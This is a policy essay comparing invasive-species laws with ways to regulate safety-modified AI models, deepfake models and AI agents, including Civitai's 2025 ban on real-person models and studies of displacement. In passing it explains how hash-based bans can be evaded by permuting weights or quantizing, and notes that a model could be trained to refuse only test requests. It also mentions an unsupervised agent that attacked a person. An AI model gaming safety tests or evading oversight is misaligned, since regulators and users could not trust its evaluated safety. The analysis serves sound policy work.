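The modern Lacey Act uses a prohibited list, so people may import any animal the list doesn't name. Under a permitted list, people may import only the animals it names. The difference matters most for species that nobody has studied, because a permitted list keeps them out until someone makes a case for them.

The United States had something close to the second system for almost half a century. The original law barred every foreign wild mammal and bird unless the importer had a permit (Jewell 2020, *A century of injurious wildlife listing under the Lacey Act*). Few came in, though the scarcity of air freight at the time may also have kept numbers down. Officials recorded those that did, including the gorilla, chimpanzee and 593 canaries that arrived from Germany on the airship Graf Zeppelin in 1929. Congress dropped the general ban in the late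 1940s (Jewell dates the change to 1948, Alexander to 1949), and the Service's history suggests this was probably an accident of redrafting.

Australia and New Zealand still put the burden on the importer. Under Australia's Environment Protection and Biodiversity Conservation Act 1999, people may import a live animal only if its species is on an official list of suitable species, and anyone who wants to import an unlisted species has to get it assessed and added. New Zealand's Hazardous Substances and New Organisms Act 1996 requires approval for any kind of organism that was not already in the country in July 1998.

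The European Union's prohibited list, under Regulation 1143/2014, is much stricter than the American one. The European Commission proposes species based on risk assessments, and a committee of member states votes on them. The list covers both plants and animals. It began with 37 species in 2016 and had 88 by 2022. Nobody may import, keep, breed, sell, transport or release a listed species without special permission, and member states must watch for new arrivals and try to eradicate them. The ban therefore doesn't stop at the border, as the American one does, but it still depends on officials naming the right species in time.

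American legislators have tried to move back towards the older approach. A 2013 bill in Congress, which never became law, would have made importers pay for a review of each non-native species they brought in and given the Service 180 days to decide. More than 80 groups endorsed it, according to Michigan State University Extension. Reptile breeders objected that a national rule would restrict the whole country because of southern Florida's climate, even though a python released in most other states would die in its first winter.

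The breeders' objection doesn't apply to AI, because a model runs as well in Ohio as in Florida. But scale would be a much bigger problem for a permitted list of models than for a list of species. Hugging Face alone hosts more than two million models, and a regulator would have to examine each model before anyone could publish it. Once a species is approved, an importer can bring in thousands of animals, but a hobbyist who fine-tunes a model produces a new one, which would need its own approval.

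### What a list of models would name

The narrowest option is to ban specific files. Software can reduce any file to a short fingerprint, called a hash, and a host site could check the hash of every upload against a list of banned ones almost instantly. This would catch only exact copies, because standard hashing methods are designed to reveal tampering, so the smallest change to a file gives a completely different hash. Someone could evade the ban by altering one weight out of eight billion, saving the model in another format, or making a quantized version for home computers. The largest distributors of safety-modified models routinely make such quantized versions.

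An uploader can even change the hash without changing anything the model does. One simple part of a neural network computes

y = W₂ f(W₁x)

where x is the input, W₁ and W₂ are grids of weights, and f is applied to each intermediate value separately. If someone shuffles the rows of W₁ and shuffles the columns of W₂ to match, the network gives the same answer to every question, but the file is different. With 1,000 intermediate values, the number of possible shuffles has more than 2,500 digits. A regulator could compare the weights themselves, since a light fine-tune usually leaves them close to those of the parent model. That should work against a careless uploader. Against a determined one, the checker would have to undo the shuffling first.

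A broader option is to list a base model together with all its descendants, much as the Service lists a whole genus. Renaming a descendant then wouldn't take it off the list. In 2025, the Service deleted the names of 201 salamander species from its regulation and kept only the genera, because scientists keep revising the species. But switching to a broader name can drop a species from the list. In 1952, the government listed both the European rabbit and the European hare. A 1965 rule replaced them with the rabbit's genus, which doesn't include the hare, so the hare was no longer listed. Alexander found no indication of whether anyone intended that.

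The main problem with banning a whole family of models is that most of its members are harmless. Most new adaptations start from Alibaba's Qwen models, so banning Qwen and its descendants would stop most hobbyists' work to reach the small share of models whose safeguards people had removed. The Service could list every snakehead in ten weeks partly because few Americans would miss them. A ban on a model family would also depend on uploaders honestly recording which model theirs came from, and it would give them a new reason not to.

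The regulator could instead list a capability, for example by banning any model that complies with more than half of a standard set of harmful requests. In Sokhansanj's tests, that limit would have separated the average modified model from the average unmodified one. But DeepSeek's unmodified model complied with 39% of the requests, so a slightly stricter limit would have banned a major developer's official release. Somebody would also have to test every model, and an uploader could train a model to refuse the test requests and little else.

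Agents are even harder to ban by name. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh consisted of OpenClaw, some written instructions, a few accounts and whichever company's model it was using at the time. A ban on OpenClaw would have affected hundreds of thousands of people to stop one of them, and the operator could have evaded a ban on the agent's name by renaming it. A law could sensibly prohibit conduct, such as leaving an agent running unsupervised, but it would then be regulating operators rather than a kind of agent.

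### Laws that ban a purpose

Most lawmakers who want to ban a class of AI tool have defined it by its purpose. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would create an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying anything made or adapted to generate images of child sexual abuse, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The bill was still before the House of Lords at the start of 2026. Its wording covers both fine-tuned models and small add-on files, even if someone renames the file or changes its hash.

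Other measures concern nudification tools, which turn an ordinary photograph of someone into a fake nude. The British government announced in December 2025 that it would ban them. In March 2026, the European Parliament and the Council of the EU each backed amending the EU's AI Act to ban AI that produces non-consensual intimate images. The Act already prohibits a short list of practices, including some kinds of social scoring and harmful manipulation. These prohibitions also describe uses and effects rather than naming products, and violations carry fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover.

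The Lacey Act bans an animal whatever the owner wants it for, and considers purpose only when making exceptions for a few animals for zoos and laboratories. This works because a python's habits don't depend on why someone bought it. But one person may use a general image model to design furniture while another uses it to make abuse images, so a ban on that kind of model would apply to both.

A purpose test is weak because someone has to prove the purpose. Some Civitai uploaders probably disguised what their models were for to stay within the site's terms, and uploaders facing prison would be more careful still. Investigators have other evidence, such as the training images, the sample pictures that uploaders post to attract users, and the uploaders' messages. It is hard to give an innocent explanation for a model trained on pictures of one private individual. But a safety-modified language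 model usually has no particular purpose. Its maker has removed refusals in general, and can truthfully say that the model is for fiction, security research or avoiding lectures. Purpose bans therefore suit specialised image tools quite well but miss most safety-modified language models.

### The EU's one-third rule

The EU also requires the developers, or "providers", of general-purpose models to document how they trained them, among other duties. Under guidelines the European Commission published in July 2025, someone who modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold becomes a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for the most powerful models.

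Almost no hobbyist comes near this threshold. A common estimate is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. A model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens, would have taken about 7.2 × 10^23 operations. Fine-tuning it would reach one third of that only after another 5 trillion tokens. A hobbyist who uses 10 million tokens, which is plenty to change a model's manner, needs about 4.8 × 10^17 operations, or one 500,000th of the threshold. Some techniques for removing refusals involve hardly any training, and repackaging a model for home computers often involves none.

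The rule leaves out practically everyone who publishes safety-modified models, as well as the makers of deepfake models. This isn't really a drafting mistake, because the Commission wanted to spare small businesses the paperwork of a model developer, and computing power is a fair guide to how much someone has changed a model's general abilities. But it is almost no guide to whether the safeguards still work. A rule aimed at safety-modified models would need to be based directly on whether the safeguards work, however much computing power the modification used.

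### Speech, research and speed

In the United States, a ban on publishing certain models would face a First Amendment challenge. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to communicate ideas. It is less clear whether that protection covers model weights, since nobody can read them the way a programmer reads code, but people who publish a model on principle would certainly argue that doing so is a form of expression.

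Protection for code isn't absolute, however. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), another appeals court accepted that a program for breaking the copy protection on DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against posting it online because the order was aimed at what the program did. A government could defend a ban on nudification tools on the same grounds, but would have a harder time with language models. The usual objection to a safety-modified chatbot is to the information it provides, and banning a tool for that reason looks much more like censorship. Even the British offence might need changes to survive in an American court, since in 2002 the Supreme Court struck down a ban on child pornography made without real children. A permitted list would be even more vulnerable, because nobody could publish without an official's prior approval.

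Some researchers object to bans for a different reason. They need models without safeguards to study attacks or to train systems that detect abuse. The Lacey Act allows researchers to keep banned species under permit, and something similar is feasible for models. In November 2025, the British government proposed letting authorised bodies test whether AI models can produce child abuse images, which would otherwise be a crime. A laboratory can contain a model more easily than a snake, by keeping it on a computer with no internet connection, but a leak would be worse than an escape because nobody can recapture a file. Permits also favour institutions, and plenty of useful work on open-weight models comes from amateurs who wouldn't know how to apply for one.

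The objection about speed seems to me the most damaging, and the salamander case only partly answers it. A listing takes four years on average, according to Michigan State University Extension. At the rate Lin and colleagues recorded in March 2025, people would upload about 42,000 uncensored models in that time. An interim rule like the one for salamanders could take effect within weeks, and host sites, which can write their own bans, could act within hours. Both would still come after the upload, and even a few days may be too long for a popular model.

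The successes that Jewell and Fuller describe were all species that the Service listed before they became established in the American wild. The Service could act that early because the animals already existed elsewhere, often with a record of damage it could study. A modified model doesn't exist until somebody makes it, and within a day it may be on hundreds of computers. A legislature can therefore name in advance only the model's purpose or the method people would use to make it.

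## Banning sale and possession

The Lacey Act mainly restricts imports of the species it lists as harmful. Other laws ban selling, keeping or releasing such species. Bans have worked best against large commercial trades. After the European Union banned wild bird imports in 2005, far fewer new foreign bird species appeared in the wild in Spain and Portugal. Bans have been less effective against plant nurseries and private sellers, and a ban on keeping an animal can backfire if owners respond by releasing it.

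The closest test in AI began in May 2025, when Civitai banned models that imitate real people. Civitai was then the main host for such models. It deleted tens of thousands of them, and users copied thousands to Hugging Face. Several studies have since found many surviving models and no fall in the number of fake sexual images, but none can separate the effects of Civitai's ban from those of other events that spring.

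### Import, sale, possession and release

A ban on release targets the harm most directly, but it is the hardest to enforce. Nobody saw owners release the first pythons into the Everglades, and enforcing a ban would have required a witness. Lawmakers therefore often ban an earlier step that officials can see, such as sale or possession.

| What the law bans | Where officials can see it | What it means for people who already own one | Closest AI equivalent |
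|---|---|---|---|
| Import | Ports | They can keep, breed and sell it | Blocking downloads from abroad |
| Sale | Shops, fairs and advertisements | They can keep it but not sell it | A host site's ban on offering a model |
| Possession | Private homes | They must give it up or get a permit | An offence of having the file |
| Release | Almost nowhere | They can keep it but not let it go | A ban on uploading a model or leaving an agent unattended |

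Sales bans may be more useful for AI models than for pet snakes. A pet shop's customer may release a snake years after buying it, but uploading a model supplies it to users and puts it beyond the uploader's control at the same time. A host site that refuses a model therefore prevents both its supply and its release.

These laws protect places from invasive species. People sometimes confuse them with CITES, the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species, which restricts trade in wild animals and plants to protect the traded species themselves. For most of the species that CITES covers, including the Burmese python, the exporting country must find that the export won't threaten the species' survival in the wild. A permit to ship pythons to Miami is therefore based on the effect on wild pythons in Asia, and doesn't mean that Florida can safely receive them. A species that is common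 at home may need no CITES permit at all, however much damage it would do elsewhere. CITES has no AI counterpart, because copying a model doesn't use up the original.

### What trade bans achieved

The best-studied ban is the European Union's ban on wild bird imports, which was meant to keep out bird flu, not invasive species. The EU suspended imports in October 2005 and made the ban permanent in 2007. Reino and colleagues (2017), in *Networks of global bird invasion altered by regional trade ban*, used CITES records from 1995 to 2011 to map the trade in wild-caught birds between countries. The recorded trade fell from about 1.3 million birds a year to about 130,000, but new trade routes appeared, mainly towards North America, sub-Saharan Africa, and South and Southeast Asia. Reino and colleagues concluded that a ban would have to be global to prevent such rerouting.

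The rerouting was small compared with the trade that disappeared. European countries had been buying about two-thirds of the birds. If everyone else had gone on buying as before, the trade would have fallen to about 430,000 birds a year, more than three times the actual figure. Something besides the European ban must also have reduced the trade, and other countries' fear of bird flu is a likely candidate. The records leave out smuggled birds and species that CITES doesn't cover.

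In *The European trade ban on wild birds reduced invasion risks*, Cardador and colleagues (2019) studied 398 foreign bird species that people had introduced into the wild in Spain and Portugal between 1912 and 2015. The number of newly introduced species per year rose exponentially, along with imports, until 2005 and then dropped sharply. Pet shops still had birds to sell, because breeders replaced wild-caught birds with captive-bred ones, which are less likely to survive after an escape.

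This is strong evidence that the ban worked, though there was no comparison country without one. The severe recession in Spain and Portugal from 2008 may also have reduced sales of all exotic birds, but the decline had begun before then. The ban protected Europe even if some of the birds were sold elsewhere, such as in Mexico, because those birds couldn't escape in Europe.

Plant bans in the United States have a worse record. In *Invaders for sale*, Beaury, Patrick and Bradley (2021) searched the catalogues of nurseries and online sellers for 1,285 plants that are invasive in the country and found 61% of them on sale. The plants on sale included half of the species that at least one state regulates and 20% of those on the federal list of noxious weeds, such as cogongrass.

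The 20% figure for federally restricted plants is better evidence of weak enforcement than the figure for state-regulated plants. Federal restrictions apply everywhere, whereas a nursery may legally sell a plant in Ohio that Indiana has banned. Neither figure measures how many plants people bought, or how many more they would have bought without the rules.

Researchers can use online advertisements to separate illegal sales from legal ones. For *Weed wide web*, Maher and colleagues (2023) collected about 235,000 plant advertisements from a popular Australian classifieds site over a year and examined a sample of 10,000. They found 1,415 offers of plants that at least one state or territory prohibits. Only 411 of these offers were illegal where the seller was. The other 1,004 (71%) were legal there, though a buyer could have carried the plant across a state border.

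American pet laws have similar gaps. Pratt and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying inconsistencies in exotic pet regulations that perpetuate trade in risky species*, found that conflicting state rules help keep risky animals on the market. A dealer in a permissive state can supply customers in a strict one, and customers may not know the rules differ.

Sellers can also switch to a different animal. In 1997 the European Union stopped imports of the red-eared slider, a small American turtle that often outgrows its tank. Dealers began to import other turtles, including the yellow-bellied slider, which belongs to the same species. The EU closed that gap in 2016 by banning the whole species. This is displacement, in which a banned activity moves to another place, product or platform. Whether it matters depends on where the activity goes. The danger to Europe fell when captive-bred parrots replaced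 wild ones, but not when one slider replaced another.

### People who already own one

A ban on selling an animal does not address those already in people's homes. Owners who suddenly face a permit, a fee or a fine may get rid of their pets, and releasing them into a pond costs less than taking them to a vet. The releases would also happen close together in time, making the animals more likely to find mates.

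Japan had good reason to worry that requiring permits for invasive pets would lead owners to dump them. Its environment ministry estimated that about 1.1 million households kept 1.6 million red-eared sliders, and that another 650,000 kept 5.4 million American crayfish. Under the country's ordinary rules for invasive species, owners would have needed permits to keep them. If owners had dumped just 1% of the sliders instead, 16,000 more turtles would have entered ponds and rivers. Since June 2023, Japan has instead banned importing, selling and releasing both animals, but owners may keep them without a permit or give them to another household for free. Someone who releases one can face up to three years in prison or a fine of up to 3 million yen.

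The European Union lets people keep a pet until it dies if they had it before its species was added to the list, but they must keep it securely and prevent it from breeding. Shops get one year to sell their remaining stock to the public, and two years to pass it to research institutions or zoos, or to kill it humanely. The year of further sales makes the ban easier on shops but puts banned animals in more households, and some of these animals, such as slider turtles, can live for decades.

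Florida went further in 2021, when it added 16 reptiles to its prohibited list, including several pythons, tegu lizards and green iguanas. Owners of pet tegus and iguanas had about three months to apply for a free permit and have their animals microchipped. They could then keep those animals but not replace them. Some businesses could go on selling tegus and iguanas until June 2024.

The state also runs an amnesty programme with regular surrender days, when people can hand in exotic pets free of charge and without penalty, even if they held them illegally. Approved adopters then take the animals. This should help owners who can't find anyone to take a large snake. People use the programme, but the number of animals they hand in doesn't measure how many they would otherwise have released.

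The evidence on whether such rules reduce releases is thin and not very encouraging. In *What's next?*, Maceda-Veiga and colleagues (2019) reported that people in Spain were releasing exotic pets almost as often seven years after new invasive-species regulations as before. Sales bans could still reduce releases in the long run, because a turtle bought before the rules might live another twenty years, but a government shouldn't expect quick results. No before-and-after count of releases seems to exist yet for Japan's rule.

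Someone with a banned AI model has much less reason to release it than someone with a banned pet, because the file costs nothing to keep, doesn't grow, and is easy to hide. A law against possessing it would mostly catch people whose computers the police were searching for some other reason. But an approaching ban can set off a burst of releases, because people who fear losing access to a model upload copies to keep it available.

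Japan's rule is a sensible pattern for safety-modified language models. People could keep and study the models at home but not distribute them. Researchers and hobbyists would lose little, and the authorities could concentrate on uploads, which are visible. The weakness is that anyone who keeps a copy could upload it again later.

Existing owners are even less of a problem with agents, because an operator can switch off an unwanted one. A rule against leaving an agent unattended would be better targeted than a ban on possessing the software, but the offence, like releasing a pet, happens out of sight. Enforcement would mostly begin after the people running a website noticed the agent's behaviour. Companies that supply models to the operator could then refuse service, but an operator with several suppliers, such as the operator of the agent MJ Rathbun, could carry on after one refusal.

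### Civitai's ban on models of real people

Until 2025, Civitai's rules for models resembled a law that lets shops sell a snake but forbids customers to release it. Users could upload models of real people and of particular sex acts, but they could not use the site to make explicit images of a real person. Maiberg (2025), in *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*, describes how people got around this by downloading both kinds of model and combining them on their own computers, where Civitai couldn't see the misuse.

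Civitai didn't fully enforce the rule on its own pages either. The site had a marketplace where users offered payment for models and images they wanted. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, examined 4,847 of these requests, made between October 2023 and January 2025, and confirmed that 323 were for deepfakes of real people. In some of those, users openly asked for explicit content.

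The pressure to change came mainly from payment companies. On 23 April 2025, Civitai banned several kinds of extreme sexual content. It also made content showing real people harder to find and stopped people from earning money from it, according to 404 Media's *Payment Processors Force AI Site Civitai to Remove Incest and Diapers*. Its card processor still cut the site off in May. Civitai then announced it would remove all models and images of real people. It called this "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish within the week.

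Civitai also cited the EU's AI Act and the Take It Down Act, which President Trump had just signed. The Take It Down Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images of someone without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them on request. It targets the images rather than the models that make them. The new laws probably made payment companies and Civitai more nervous, but the deadline came from the payment talks.

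Payment companies can act much faster than a legislature. 404 Media's *Payment Processors Are Pushing AI Porn Off Its Biggest Platforms* reported that they also pushed Tensor.Art, a rival of Civitai, into restricting pornographic models and depictions of celebrities. But they can only threaten sites that need them. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025), in *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, note that Civitai turned to cryptocurrency when it lost card payments, and that many forums offer fake sexual images for free. Payment companies also don't have to explain their decisions to the public. Unlike an importer of a listed animal, a creator whose harmless model disappears because of a payment contract has no court or regulator to appeal to.

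The ban affected a large part of Civitai. *Perpetuating Misogyny with Generative AI* (2025) surveyed 221,304 models and other files on the site and found that 33,804 (15%) imitated a real person. Civitai also hosted almost all the deepfake models that Hawkins and colleagues had found, so its ban covered nearly the whole visible supply.

Users had started to organise before the ban. When Civitai revealed earlier in May that payment companies were pressuring it, some users set up a group to save the site's models, and the group soon had more than 100 members. In another group, people urged one another to download models of real people before they disappeared, but found that many had already gone. One of the archivists told Maiberg that they could not back up "many thousands" of models.

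By July, users had uploaded more than 5,000 of the banned models to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*. That was about a tenth of the models Civitai had deleted, which numbered at least 50,000. This is the clearest evidence that the ban displaced models to other sites, because users moved them to save them from it.

The one-tenth figure could understate or overstate what survived. Archivists may well have saved the most popular models first, in which case their copies would have accounted for much more than a tenth of downloads. People also kept private copies and used other websites. But models are harder to find among anonymous copies than on a site with sample pictures and a search page. Nobody has published download figures for the copies, so the change in actual use is unknown.

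Hugging Face's rules already prohibited sexual content made without the subject's consent. But Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn* found the models still online more than a week after 404 Media's report. It also found that a sexual model with the likeness of a teenage actress had been online for almost five months. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) cites a delay of that length as evidence that Hugging Face was slow to act. The criticism is fair, but somebody must have uploaded that model before Civitai's ban, so it isn't an example of displacement.

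### What later studies measured

Wang, Xu and Lin (2026), in *Monet*, found signs of a mass migration from Civitai. They searched eight websites for image models that broke at least one major host's rules and found 23,947, counting versions and copies separately. The biggest jump came in April 2025. Most of that month's models were on an archive site, and 79% of those were dated 24 April, the day after Civitai tightened its rules.

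The ban on real people can't have been the cause, because Civitai didn't announce it until a month after that date. The April rules may have prompted the move, but everything in the archive was copied from elsewhere, so its operators might just have imported a large batch that day. "Migration" is a misleading word for most of it, since only 997 of the archive's 8,318 models (12%) had disappeared from the site they came from. The abstract seems to apply the 12% to all the harmful models in the study, but 997 is only 4% of those.

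Users added 451 of these rule-breaking models to Civitai in April and 446 in May. This suggests the April rules did little to discourage uploads, although the count probably leaves out models that Civitai deleted before the researchers searched. The count is also a poor measure of deepfakes, because only 935 of the 23,947 models imitated real people. Most of the rest produced other sexual images or copyrighted characters.

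Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured the images rather than the models. On 28 April 2025 the House of Representatives passed the Take It Down Act, and a week later one of the largest websites for deepfake pornography closed. They asked whether people then posted fewer fakes on three other forums. For each section of a forum that contained fakes, they built a "synthetic control", which is a prediction of how busy the section would have been if nothing had happened. The prediction is a weighted average of other sections of the same forum:

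Ŷ(t) = w₁Y₁(t) + w₂Y₂(t) + … + wₙYₙ(t)

Here Y₁(t) is the number of posts in the first comparison section in week t, and so on for the other comparison sections. The weights w are zero or more and add up to one. The researchers chose the weights that best reproduced the affected section's activity before 28 April, then compared the prediction with actual activity over the next 23 weeks.

They repeated the exercise for each comparison section, as though it had been the affected one, to see whether a gap could be due to chance. A rank of 1 in the table means that the section that was actually affected differed from its prediction more than any comparison section did, allowing for how well the prediction had fitted beforehand.

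| Section | Average posts per week above or below prediction | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes on forum A | +737 | 1 of 27 |
| AI-generated images on forum B | +103 | 1 of 51 |
| Fakes on forum B | +17 | 23 of 43 |
| Celebrities on forum B | −65 | 8 of 48 |
| Requests on an anonymous message board | +3,294 | 1 of 10 |

The message board's figure is the largest but also the least reliable. With only ten sections to compare, any given section would rank first by chance one time in ten. The board had also been offline from 14 to 25 April, so its recovery overlapped with the period under study. But most of the requests were relevant, as 86% of a sample of 1,000 opening posts asked for a fake sexual image of someone. On forum A, activity had begun to exceed the prediction in mid-March, around a deadline under Britain's Online Safety Act. Users may have been anticipating tougher rules, or something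 else may have been driving the growth.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the activity had moved rather than shrunk, but their figures suggest that displacement can't fully explain the increase. The site that closed had accumulated 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 134 a week. Forum A alone gained more than five times that many each week. Even if the closed site had become much busier towards the end, many of the extra posts probably came from growing demand and better tools. The study also can't isolate the effect of Civitai's ban, which came about four weeks into the 23-week period. The results do make a large overall fall in fake sexual images on these forums unlikely. Only the celebrity section on forum B fell below its prediction, and that drop was within the range of chance.

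In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected links that people shared on an anonymous message board between 27 January and 8 March 2026, and found 1,451 working links to explicit models. Almost all of them led to a single archive site. Of the models on that site, 63% had at some point disappeared from their original host, usually Civitai or Hugging Face, but people could still download them.

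The researchers started with models that were still available and found that 63% had been deleted by the time they checked. This isn't the share of deleted models that survive. About 900 deleted models were still available. If hosts had deleted 1,000 such models in all, 90% would have survived, but if they had deleted 10,000, only 9% would have. The 63% would be the same in both cases. People are also more likely to link to an archive when the original has vanished, which pushes the figure up. The study has no sample from before Civitai's ban and doesn't separate models that a host banned from those that their makers withdrew. It shows that deletion often fails for models that people still want, but not how often it fails overall.

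The same study suggests that models of particular people are becoming less important. Non-celebrities made up 56% of the people in the images and videos it identified. Newer software can produce a fake from one photograph, without a model trained on that person. A ban like Civitai's therefore protects actresses better than it protects classmates and colleagues. Even when someone has trained a model of a particular person, Maiberg notes, automated checks can't recognise that person if they aren't famous.

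*It Takes a Forum* (Medeiros, Kohno and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to showing how the ban affected users. It analysed 282,154 comments posted on a message board between June and November 2025 and found a brief rise in mentions of models and other resources in July and August, which it describes as possible displacement from Civitai. The data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they can't show whether these mentions were more common that summer than in the months before.

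The users' posts are more informative than the monthly totals. One user complained in July that people had been forced to make private replacements since Civitai's ban and that models of two women could not be found anywhere, so the archivists had evidently missed some. People who can't make a model also depend on those who can. Medeiros and colleagues could match only 62 of 17,702 requests for images with a response. Their software probably missed many replies, but a large share of the requests may have gone unanswered.

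But people can learn, and removing models from a host doesn't remove what they know, so the shortage may be temporary. The researchers followed 71 named users who began posting images after first taking part in other ways. Forty had previously exchanged messages with someone giving instructions.

Making models harder to get can still be useful. Kamachee and colleagues argue that obstacles reduce harm even when determined people can overcome them. Their best example is Stable Diffusion, a family of open-weight image models. Its developer, Stability AI, filtered adult images out of the training data for version 2. Users could have trained the missing ability back in, but few did. Kamachee and colleagues later found only 186 adaptations of version 2 tagged as explicit on Civitai, compared with 37,075 for version 1.

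They didn't need to, because version 1 was still available. Kamachee and colleagues acknowledge that version 2 may also have been unpopular for other reasons. The example shows that most people take the easiest route, which helps a ban only if the next-easiest route is much harder. After Civitai's ban, the next-easiest route for many models was another free website.

### Notice periods and rival hosts

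Announcing a wildlife ban in advance helps when it gives owners time to register a snake or find it a new home. Shops can sell more animals before the deadline, but the number of snakes can't double overnight. Thousands of people can copy an AI model in an afternoon, so a notice period during which the public can still download a banned model defeats much of the ban's purpose.

Civitai's formal notice period was more careful than that. It said that uploaders could still reach their models for a short time before deletion, and it seems to have hidden many from everyone else almost at once. This access probably did little harm, because most uploaders would already have had the files. The weeks of publicity about payment companies did more damage, because they gave archivists time to organise. A host in the same position would do better to hide the models before announcing anything, then let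 uploaders retrieve their work privately or appeal. That would be hard on people who use such models legitimately, including anyone who made a model of themselves, but the host can restore a model it removed by mistake, while it can't recall copies that people have downloaded.

Secrecy has limits, though, because lawmakers debate bills in public and users can see when a site loses its card payments. Some copying is probably unavoidable, so the outcome depends largely on what other hosts do with the copies.

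The comparison with European birds is least reassuring here. A ban by Civitai should matter, because the site had an even larger share of the visible supply of deepfake models than Europe had of the trade in wild birds. But the bird trade's move to other continents took the birds farther from Europe, whereas a model that moves from Civitai to Hugging Face is no farther from its users and leaves the woman it imitates no safer.

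Wang and colleagues traced 3,820 of the archived files to Hugging Face, where only 424 accounts had uploaded them. Most of the folders had no useful description, which makes it harder for other users to recognise and report them. One company could investigate that many accounts, although the people behind them may open new ones. If Hugging Face had removed the copies within days, archivists could still have shared files privately, but casual users would have had much more trouble finding them. Prompt removal by Hugging Face would probably have achieved more than a shorter notice period at the first host.

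## Making releasers pay for the harm

A ban requires officials to decide in advance which animals or models are too dangerous. A government can instead let people decide for themselves what to release and make them pay for any harm, which should encourage them to be careful. This has mostly failed with invasive species. Montana has documented more than 600 illegal fish introductions and prosecuted about a dozen.

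Liability looks weak against hobbyists who publish modified models, and a new EU law on defective products exempts most of them. It looks more promising against operators of AI agents, who stay in control for longer and whose victims can often sue.

### Fault, strict liability, fines and cost recovery

Under fault liability, a victim can claim compensation only by proving that the defendant caused the harm carelessly or on purpose. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove either. If a python escapes and does damage even though its owner took every sensible precaution, the owner owes nothing under fault liability but must pay for the full loss under strict liability. The victim still has to prove who owned the snake and that it did the damage.

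Strict liability also affects how much of a risky activity people take on. A careful python owner can buy ten more snakes without owing anything extra under a fault rule, but under strict liability each additional snake increases what the owner can expect to pay.

A fine is a punishment for breaking a rule. It goes to the state, and an offender may owe one even if the release did no harm. In cost recovery, a public body repairs the damage and bills whoever caused it. A law can provide for both, so a releaser might owe more than the maximum fine.

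### Wild animals and pets

American judges have long used both liability rules for animals. Under the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of their case law, people who keep wild animals are strictly liable for the harm the animals do. But the *Restatement* isn't binding, and according to vLex's *Section 16.17 Wild Animals or Abnormally Dangerous Domestic Animals* (2016), no Missouri court had ruled on whether the wild-animal rule applied there.

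Pet owners are strictly liable only if they knew, or had reason to know, that their animal was abnormally dangerous. A memo for the Alaska Legislature describes this as giving dogs "one free bite". The nickname is slightly misleading, since a dog that keeps lunging at visitors can alert its owner to the danger without biting anyone. If the animal had shown no such tendency, the victim must prove negligence, as the Washington Court of Appeals (2015) explained. New York didn't allow negligence claims over dog bites until April 2025, when its highest court let victims choose between negligence and strict liability, according to the New York Appellate Digest (2025).

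Strict liability covers only the kind of harm that makes the animal dangerous, according to CALI's *Strict Liability and Animals*, a lesson for law students. A python's keeper would be strictly liable if the python squeezed a child, but probably not if a visitor tripped over it. Liability for a foreign animal continues after it escapes, because the Restatement makes an exception only for native animals that have returned to the wild. In theory, the owner of a python that escaped in Florida could have to pay for a neighbour's dog that it ate years later. It is much less clear who would pay for harm done by the python's descendants.

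### Damage to nature

The worst damage from Florida's pythons is to wildlife. Raccoon and opossum numbers in the Everglades have fallen by 99%, according to research that Stone and Stone cite. Nobody owns these wild animals, so no private person can sue for lost property. A public body usually has to bring the claim, and it needs a law that allows it to.

The EU's invasive-species regulation has a cost-recovery clause based on the principle that the polluter pays. The version that Britain kept after leaving the EU, *Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2020), directs authorities to "aim to recover the costs" of preventing and repairing the damage, but doesn't require them to succeed. The European Commission's *Review of the application of Regulation (EU) No 1143/2014* (2021) put the cost of complying with the regulation at about €75 million over four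 years in the 19 countries that gave estimates. Member states reported paying for this work from national, local and EU funds. The review has no section on recovering money from the people who released the species.

A separate law, the Environmental Liability Directive, can force a business to restore what it has damaged. But the European Commission's *Evaluation of Directive 2004/35/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) explains that the directive covers only "operators" engaged in an occupation. That might include a reptile dealer, but it wouldn't include a pet owner. This is a serious gap, because 13 member states told the Commission that escaped pets were among their priority routes for invasive species.

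Even the dealer would be hard to hold liable. Strict liability under the directive applies only to a list of hazardous activities, and selling pets isn't on it. For anything else, the authorities must prove fault, and they can act only on significant damage to protected species and habitats. The same limits applied in 2023, when plastic pellets from a container lost in a shipping accident washed up along the Spanish coast and required a major clean-up. Carrying pellets isn't on the list either, so the directive could apply only if the operator had been at fault and the pellets had done significant damage to biodiversity.

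Member states reported almost 600 cases under the directive between 2013 and 2022, about two-thirds of them in Poland and Greece. Five countries reported none between 2007 and 2022. The numbers differ partly because authorities prefer to use their national laws. The Commission also found that the companies responsible for major damage often go bankrupt, and that some corporate groups deliberately keep little money in the company that would be liable.

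### What releasers have paid

State laws against release seem strict as written. Florida prohibits releasing any non-native animal without a permit, and Wyoming allows a fine of up to $10,000 and a year in jail. But courts have usually demanded much smaller sums from people who moved fish illegally.

| Release or import | What the offender had to pay | Cost of undoing it |
|---|---|---|
| Perch, Lake Mary Ronan, Montana, 1992 | $515 fine; $1,500 bill successfully challenged | About $1 million |
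| Grass carp, private pond, Montana | $3,500 | Included in the penalty |
| Smallmouth bass, Sloan's Lake, Wyoming | $870 in fines | Not reported |
| Catfish, Plainfield, Illinois, 2021 | $227 in fines and fees; $10,500 in restitution | Not reported |

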